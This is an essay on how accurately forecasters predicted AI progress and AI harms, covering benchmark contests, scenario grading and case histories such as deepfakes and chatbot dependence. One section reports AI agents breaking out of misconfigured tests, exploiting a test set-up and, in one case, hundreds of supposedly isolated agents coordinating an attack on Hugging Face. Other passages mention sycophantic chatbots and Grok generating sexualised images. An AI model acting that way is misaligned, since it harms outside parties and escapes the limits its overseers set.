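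One benchmark isn't enough to show that safety progress generally falls short of forecasts. The robustness result was 3.8 points below the forecast, within the range the forecasters considered plausible, while the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of their forecasts. Even an unbiased forecast of this kind is too high about half the time. The table is also consistent with the forecasters having underestimated language models, since the two text results were far above the forecasts and the image and video results were close to them.

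A single result can also depend heavily on the deadline. The MATH record of 50.3% appeared on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the new one had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which may have made them look overconfident. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

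Steinhardt's review a year later covered only MATH and MMLU, not robustness. It showed that some people could predict capability well. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the 2023 results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both close to his median. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range.

Sarma and colleagues' summary of the contest, that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, overstates the evidence about experts. Nobody had collected formal forecasts from experts in the first year, and Steinhardt was relying on informal conversations. When experts gave numerical forecasts in 2022, they seemed to do better than superforecasters.

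### Rare harms that did not happen

Those experts were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The organisers reviewed them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

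Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

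The resolved questions about AI concerned benchmarks and other signs of progress rather than harm. Other resolved questions concerned dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons, but it is hard to learn much from them. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

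When harms are rare, forecasters who say they won't happen tend to score better over a short period. If ten unrelated disasters each have a 5% chance of happening within three years, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who said 1% for each will get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 5%.

A good record on short-term questions also can't show whose warnings to believe. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The later review found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Some of the remaining questions resolve in 2030, including one about the share of people in rich countries who are working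 or looking for work. AI might affect that share, but so would ageing and recessions.

Publishing a question about harm can be risky, unlike publishing one about mathematics scores. The Forecasting Research Institute kept a question about pathogens out of its main tournament because the discussion might have spread dangerous information, and asked about these risks in a separate survey instead.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

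In a later survey, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked about capability, risk and social effects in the same questionnaire. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, mostly a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
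|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
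| Will it raise model autonomy from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will it raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Will it raise persuasion from medium to high? | 40% | Void |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

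The benchmark forecasts were good overall and much better than those of 2021. They also improved as evidence arrived. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

The record on the questions about risk levels is poor but very short. The three median forecasts that resolved have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The fourth question had no result because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Had it resolved "no", the average would have been 0.23, slightly better than saying 50%, while a "yes" would have made it 0.28.

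These questions also weren't really about harm, because OpenAI's levels describe what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has done it. OpenAI decides when to raise the levels, so forecasters had to predict both the model's abilities and the company's willingness to announce them.

The largest error on risk concerned the category that includes biological weapons. OpenAI's "high" level applied if a model either helped an expert invent a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a known one. Many respondents argued that AI wouldn't invent new threats, and according to Epoch AI's analysis, it apparently hadn't. But they also doubted that AI would help beginners much, and that help alone was enough to raise the level.

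The worst underestimate among the benchmarks was also about a dangerous ability, cybersecurity. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on such a test because high scores would invite scrutiny. Forecasters may tend to underestimate dangerous abilities for this reason, but two cases are far too few to establish it. The respondents did take the dangers of AI seriously. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

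The survey allows a more direct comparison between capability and social effects, because respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. But all the revenue ranges were for the same outcome, so a single surprising year could make everyone look overconfident.

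Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on social effects partly because they had poorer data. The survey gave the three companies' latest combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. The total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, closer to the actual result but still much too low.

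Forecasters also don't err consistently in one direction. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and had greatly underestimated revenue. In her next set of forecasts, she underestimated capability instead. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that by early March her January prediction of METR's time horizon for software tasks already looked clearly too low.

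### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* made many more predictions about danger, but it presented them in a story, without a probability for each. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the numerical ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first to stop them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One prediction also has two possible grades because the graph that the group published contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

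The group graded its predictions about safety and danger only in words. It judged its bioweapons prediction to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk levels. It said AI was very strong at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well AI could hack alone.

*AI 2027* also predicted some safety progress. It said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless users encouraged them. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may be a counterexample, but users provoked some of what Grok wrote, and the AI Futures Project was unsure how much the episode should count against the prediction.

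A wrong detail in a scenario isn't necessarily a forecasting error. In Filan's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained that they had deliberately included details they considered unlikely. They put the probability of the particular goals their fictional AI develops at perhaps 10% or 20%. If a scenario contained twenty details with a 20% chance each, its writers should expect about sixteen to be wrong.

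*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) graded the scenario more generously. It found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario and that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. But the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score in December was only 80.9%.

An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* appears to offer the clearest comparison between capability and risk. Its author, who works on AI adoption and has no connection with the AI Futures Project, reported in 2026 that most capability predictions were running late, while predictions about safety, security and governance were on time or early. The main example of an early one was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, according to its developer, Anthropic. *AI 2027*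 had predicted that a fictional model would do this in early 2027, about a year later.

The tracker's own totals don't clearly support this pattern:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Only four of the tracker's 53 predictions are behind schedule, and three are ahead. If most capability predictions really are late, the tracker must either include very few of them or list many as "emerging". When a reader questioned the claim that most are late, the author agreed that some of the main benchmark and revenue predictions were broadly on time. After that, the claim covered only a few specific items, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

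A bigger problem is that the categories overlap. Finding security flaws is a capability, and it is also a risk because criminals can exploit the flaws. The tracker lists the Mythos result under risk, but if it were listed under capability, it would be evidence that capabilities arrived early. The result also doesn't show that the predicted harm arrived early, since defenders can use the same ability to repair software.

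The tracker's author chose which sentences to count as predictions. AI agents now collect evidence every week and draft updates, and the author approves each change of status. The author also uses the AI Futures Project's grades as a reference, so agreement between the tracker and those grades isn't independent confirmation. The author hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about AI safety. The verdicts may still be right, and the tracker publishes the evidence for and against each one. But a fairer test would have several people list and classify the scenario's predictions before anyone looked up the results.

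The author also counts 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Ten of those are only on track, and calling a prediction on track is itself a forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its forecasts after a year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Neither total measures skill, because anyone can raise their hit rate by making easy predictions. The AI Futures Project admits that one of its own passages, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it was published. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is a useful safeguard.

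Whether capabilities seem early or late also depends on which forecast is used. Progress was far ahead of Hypermind's cautious forecasts in 2022 and behind the much bolder *AI 2027* in 2025. If risks seem to arrive "before" capabilities, the reason may only be that the scenario's forecasts were bolder for capabilities than for risks.

### How many harm questions a comparison needs

We can't tell from these records whether people are worse at predicting harm than capability, because the records contain almost no scored questions about harm from AI. Steinhardt's contest had one safety benchmark. The tournament's resolved AI questions were about progress, and the AI Digest survey covered risk levels that a company sets for itself.

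A rough calculation shows how far this is from enough. Suppose that forecasters' 80% ranges contain the right answer 80% of the time for capability but only 60% of the time for harm, which would be a large difference. For a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions of each kind would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78.

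The questions would also have to be independent, and many AI questions aren't, because one new model can decide several of them. At four risk questions a year, the AI Digest survey would take almost twenty years to collect 78. The AI Futures Project advertised the survey's next edition in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which mentions benchmark scores, revenues, "uplift" and public opinion. The LEAP panel has asked about a larger number of social effects, but most of those forecasts can't be scored yet.

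The survey's respondents overestimated both progress on software repairs and public concern, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. They came within a percentage point on FrontierMath but missed revenue by almost half, so people who predict capability well don't necessarily predict its consequences well.

Organisers could learn more by asking the same people to forecast a capability and a related harm, with the same deadline. For example, they could ask how well AI will imitate a voice in a standard test by the end of 2028, and how much money banks will report losing to voice-cloning fraud that year. If forecasters often predicted the capability correctly but got the harm wrong, that would be direct evidence that the hard part is predicting what people do with a capability.

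## Case histories: which side effects were foreseen

Few scored forecasts concern harm from AI, but old books, laws and company documents show what people expected before particular harms became common. Because these documents are dated, they give some protection against hindsight bias. Each of the five cases below compares an early written prediction, which may not be the earliest, with what happened. A prediction helps most if it gives the mechanism, the people affected, the date and the size of the harm, and if somebody acts on it.

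### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that "extremely short exposures to a relatively simple computer program could induce powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. He correctly identified the mechanism, which is that people credit a machine with understanding it doesn't have. But he was describing what he had seen, and didn't estimate when attachments to such programs would become common or how many people would form them.

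Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). One was that "Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use". This risk mainly concerned people who trust a chatbot too much or tell it private things, rather than people who can't bear to lose it. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues cite the DeepMind report in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) among work that focused on problems such as misinformation and bias, while emotional harms stayed scattered across research fields or went unnoticed.

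OpenAI later made a closer prediction about its own product. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that some testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it. OpenAI warned that users might form relationships with AI and feel less need for other people, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. It then studied the problem with MIT while continuing to sell the product. In April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

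By then, the first lawsuits had begun. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become dependent on one of the chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI after he died by suicide. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so those cases won't establish what part the chatbots played.

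The study by OpenAI and MIT included a four-week randomised trial with almost 1,000 people. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as personal, impersonal and open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so the link with loneliness may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

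Dependence on a chatbot can come with a benefit. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on companion chatbots in which some users reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Users of one such chatbot, Replika, felt intense loss when its makers changed it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own classification of conversations, and because these signs are so rare, a small error rate could change the total a lot. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chats with people who had come to harm, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Because the researchers selected users who had been harmed, the analysis shows what harmful conversations look like but not how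 common they are.

### Sexual imagery made without consent

The US Congress described part of this harm more than twenty years before the word "deepfake" existed. In the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, it warned that people could use computers to "alter innocent pictures of children" and make them sexual. Congress banned such images, along with realistic sexual images of children who don't exist. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on images of invented children but left the ban on altered pictures of real children in place.

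Congress therefore identified how the harm would happen and a group of victims, and it acted, but it didn't foresee how easy the technique would become or protect adults. In late 2017, a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, made with machine learning. Within weeks, another user had released an app for making them, and told the journalist Samantha Cole that he planned to let people swap faces "with the press of one button". His forecast was accurate, but he was trying to make it come true. The same result was a side effect for the researchers who had developed the underlying methods.

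By 2019, the main victims of deepfakes were clearly women. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The pornographic videos they examined showed only women. Still, the United States had no federal law against publishing such images of adults until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act also gave websites a year to begin removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

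The scale is now much larger. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The three million probably include some images of invented people and some that people made of themselves. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys of children in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Children may not know about every such image or may not want to report it, so the true number could be higher.

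None of the early predictions included numbers, though an estimate of how many users to expect might have mattered. A lawmaker who expected a few hundred skilled hobbyists could reasonably rely on existing laws against harassment, but those laws work much less well against an app with millions of users.

### Election deepfakes

In June 2018, *Experts Bet on First Deepfakes Political Scandal*, in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that AI researchers were betting cocktails on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get "more than 2 million views before getting debunked" by the end of that year. No such video appeared, so those who had bet against it won.

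The fear grew anyway. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI and the many elections due in that period. In one alarming case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. In another, in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election a few days before the vote, which she won with 63%.

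Studies have found much less effect than the warnings implied. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. In most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year, though this figure leaves out whatever they missed.

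Few researchers have measured how AI disinformation affects votes. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that it had measurably changed the result of the 2024 American presidential election, but said this was mainly because there was too little data on how voters respond. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 5,000 Americans were shown made-up political scandals. About 42% believed the deepfake videos, but audio and written versions of the same stories fooled people about as often. Deepfake videos may therefore do real damage, but no more than the same false stories in other formats.

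The warnings may also have prevented some of the harm. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and journalists were looking for fakes. But such measures can't explain why the fakes in the experiment were no more convincing than text.

AI may sway voters more through conversation than through the fake videos that forecasters worried about. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The chatbot mostly used arguments and factual claims, some of them false. However, participants had agreed to the conversation, and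 most voters may never have a long political discussion with a campaign's chatbot.

### Work for the young

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. A statistical model then extended those labels to 702 occupations, using nine traits such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. An occupation counted as high-risk if the model gave it a probability of computerisation above 70%. The model reproduced the original labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct.

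Frey and Osborne considered only which existing jobs machines could take over, and wrote that they were not trying to predict how employment would change. Their 47% figure still became famous as a forecast of job losses. They expected drivers, office clerks and factory workers to be affected first, and found that risk was highest for people with low pay and little education.

A later policy brief by the OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly rich countries, put only about one in seven jobs at high risk of automation but warned that "Low-skilled people and youth are among those most at risk". *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), by the Business Council of British Columbia, explains that the jobs most at risk in the underlying research were entry-level ones, and that the researchers had found no measurable damage to jobs requiring a lot of education. International Finance reported that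 the accountancy firm PwC also expected machines to threaten young people's jobs in shops and restaurants by the early 2030s, but thought those with strong science and technology skills would be safer.

The OECD later checked its forecast in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which found that from 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. It concluded that the OECD's estimates had been good predictors at the level of occupations. But food preparation assistants, the occupation with the highest risk, had the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. A forecaster who had expected the long decline of manual and clerical work to continue might have done as well.

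The best-known evidence since ChatGPT is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

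Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience.

If that is right, forecasters correctly expected young workers to be among those harmed, but were wrong about why. They expected the harm to come from automation of jobs that many young people hold, such as serving food and stacking shelves, but the exposed occupations include software development and customer service. Frey and Osborne had rated clerical work as high risk, which fits, but gave software application developers only about a 4% chance of automation. They had treated originality as an obstacle for machines. A student who learned to program because technology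 skills seemed safe may have entered one of the professions where beginners now find it hardest to get hired.

But AI may not be the main cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be those in which people can work from home (the correlation is 0.77). Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers may prefer experienced staff. In records of 243 million new hires in four countries, they found that high exposure to either AI or remote work, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019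 level when ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records since 2018, and added other possible causes one at a time:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
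| Remote work, by Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains about half. The last estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points and a 95% interval from about −19 to +3, so it is compatible with a large effect or none. Controlling for education may also hide part of AI's effect, if AI replaces exactly the knowledge people learn at university.

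The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others during the pandemic and then lost about 30. A return to normal could explain about 13 points of that loss, but not the other 17.

A bigger doubt is whether the payroll data represent the country, because they contain too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey, where the interval included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gap AI caused. The OECD's warning about the young may have come true, but the evidence is too weak to count it as a successful forecast.

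### AI agents that entered real systems during tests

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that even a robot built only to play chess "will try to break into other machines" unless its designers take special precautions. He didn't say when this would happen or whose machines they would be.

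OpenAI's *o1 System Card* described a small example in 2024. During a cybersecurity test, a fault had left the model's target unavailable, and the model used a weakness in the test's set-up to get the answer another way. The model stayed within OpenAI's systems and did no harm, but the incident was a specific warning that a model might go around the limits of a test to complete it.

In 2026, several models went much further. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about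 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

This fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, since the agents broke into other computers as a step towards an unrelated goal. It fits less well with the idea that such behaviour would arise with any goal, because developers had given the agents hacking tasks as part of cybersecurity tests. Omohundro also did not foresee that safety tests would expose outsiders to the danger.

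Developers had already acted on the general warning by trying to isolate their agents. They needed a forecast of how often isolation would fail, which depends as much on human mistakes as on the agents. A company could estimate that from its records of faulty test set-ups, even before any agent had exploited one.

### What the predictions included

| Harm | Prediction | Mechanism | People affected | Date | Size | Action before the harm was widespread |
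|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Yes | "Normal" people | No | No | Little |
| | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Partly | Chatbot users | No | No | Little |
| | OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Users, especially lonely ones | No | No | A study, while sales continued |
| Sexual imagery | US Congress, 1996 | Yes | Children only | No | No | A ban that covered children only |
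| Election deepfakes | Researchers' bet, 2018 | Yes | Candidates and voters | End of 2018 | Over 2 million views | Some, but the predicted event didn't happen |
| Work for the young | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Partly | People with low pay and little education | "Perhaps a decade or two" | 47% of jobs at risk, with no forecast of losses | Much debate |
| | OECD, 2018 | Partly | The young and low-skilled | No | About 14% of jobs at high risk | Advice on training |
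| Agents entering real systems | Omohundro, 2008 | Yes | No | No | No | Isolation of agents, which failed |

Somebody had imagined at least part of each of these five harms. But most of the predictions lacked a date and a size, and the only one precise enough to resolve was wrong. This doesn't mean that the vague ones involved better judgment, because precise predictions are easier to prove wrong. Omohundro's prediction, for example, would look much worse today if he had written "by 2015".

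The table also shows that "acted on" can mean very different things. Congress passed a law that protected some of the victims, and AI developers took a precaution that failed. OpenAI investigated a danger while continuing to sell the product. Of the three, only OpenAI had both made the prediction and had full control over the product, so this is the clearest case of a developer choosing to accept a side effect it foresaw.

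### Which cases get chosen

These five harms are a poor sample of AI's side effects because they are famous. Journalists and researchers write about harms with identifiable victims, such as a grieving family, and others then search for early warnings. Smaller harms get less attention. In January 2026, for example, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws, partly because people kept sending them worthless AI-written reports. A fair test of foresight would include many side effects like this one, and a search might find far fewer early predictions of them.

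Searching for the earliest prediction is also a very lenient test. Suppose 500 people write about the future of AI, and each has a 1% chance of mentioning a particular harm. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. But a minister in 1976 or 2008 couldn't have known which of hundreds of authors to believe.

A list of harms that occurred leaves out false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. When it released the model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People later misused more capable models in these ways, but because nobody had set a deadline for the warning, we can't say whether it was false or early.

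Some false alarms become famous, usually because they were bold and came from someone well known. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. But hundreds of duller warnings have been forgotten without anyone checking whether they came true.

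Suppose people publish 500 different warnings about AI and 25 come true, while another five harms surprise everyone. A historian who starts with the 30 harms will find that people predicted 83% of them. One who starts with the 500 warnings will find that only 5% were right. The first figure shows how often harms came with a warning, and the second shows how far to trust a new warning. Studying five known harms can't provide the second figure.

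A better study would start from a complete list made on a known date, such as the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed in 2021, and follow every item. They marked which risks people had already observed and which they only anticipated, so a researcher could separate predictions from descriptions of existing problems. The researcher would still have to decide what counts as each risk coming true, preferably before looking at what happened. To find harms missing from the list, they could take a random sample of later AI incidents and check how many fit one of the 21 descriptions. Incident databases are also incomplete, but random sampling would avoid selecting cases because they make a good story about foresight.

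## Trials of methods for anticipating consequences

The early warnings in these five cases mostly came from people who happened to think of a harm. Others have tried to make looking for harms a regular part of a project, by following a set procedure or by trying the product on a small group first. Researchers have tested several of these methods, but have rarely compared the results with what happened later.

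### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a new technology's likely effects on society, usually for lawmakers. The US Congress created the best-known institution for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. A congressional committee requested a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then gathered evidence with the help of contractors and an advisory panel, which included experts and groups that the technology might affect. Outside reviewers checked the draft. The final report set out options for Congress without recommending one.

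The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Critics complained that it duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, since a full assessment could take two years.

Nobody ran a controlled trial of OTA, for example by giving its reports to some committees and not to others, but anyone can compare its reports with what happened. In *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982), OTA expected the volume of ordinary mail to peak within ten years and fall below its 1982 level during the 1990s. OTA was right that electronic messages would replace letters, but the volume of mail rose from about 114 billion items in 1982 to 208 billion in 2000, and didn't peak until 2006. A postal service that had cut its staff on OTA's timetable would have been short of workers for years. A random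 sample of OTA's 750 reports would give a better idea of its accuracy than this one report does.

Dutch researchers developed a version called constructive technology assessment, in which assessors work with designers while the design is still easy to change. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, though the assessors still have to predict the technology's effects.

### Structured hazard analysis

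Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants often follow a fixed procedure to find hazards. Some procedures start with one part of a system and ask what would happen if it failed. Others start with a loss and work backwards to the conditions that would allow it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one of this second kind, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It has four steps, shown here for the algebra chatbot:

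1. **List the losses to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.** One loss would be that pupils can't solve algebra problems on their own. A hazard would be that they regularly see complete solutions before trying.
2. **Draw who controls what, and what information they get back.** The company sets the chatbot's rules, the chatbot gives pupils hints or solutions, and teachers set homework and see the marks.
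3. **Ask how each action could be unsafe.** An action can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too short or long. The chatbot might show a solution too early, or a teacher might move on to a new topic too soon.
4. **Work out why that might happen.** The chatbot may treat "I'm stuck" as proof that a pupil has tried. The teacher may move on because homework marks are rising, when the marks are rising because pupils are copying.

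The problem in this example could arise even if the chatbot's algebra were perfect, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal it. The company could make pupils attempt an exercise before they see the solution, and teachers could set a short weekly test for pupils to take without the chatbot.

STPA covers only the losses people list in the first step. A team that thinks only about pupils would miss the effect on private tutors. STPA also doesn't give a probability for any of the hazards it finds.

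Leveson describes a test of STPA against a real accident, which is rare in this field. The Electric Power Research Institute had specialists apply several kinds of hazard analysis to the design of a nuclear plant's control system. The specialists didn't know that a plant of this type had already had an accident, and only those using STPA identified how such an accident could happen. But the test covered only one accident, and Leveson invented STPA herself.

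### Tools that list possible harms

Many AI developers lack both the time and the training for a full hazard analysis. Some fill in an AI impact assessment, a form with questions about a system's effects. A few governments require these forms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom trial in which each team used one of three such forms to assess imaginary video chatbots, and notes that the forms had received little testing before.

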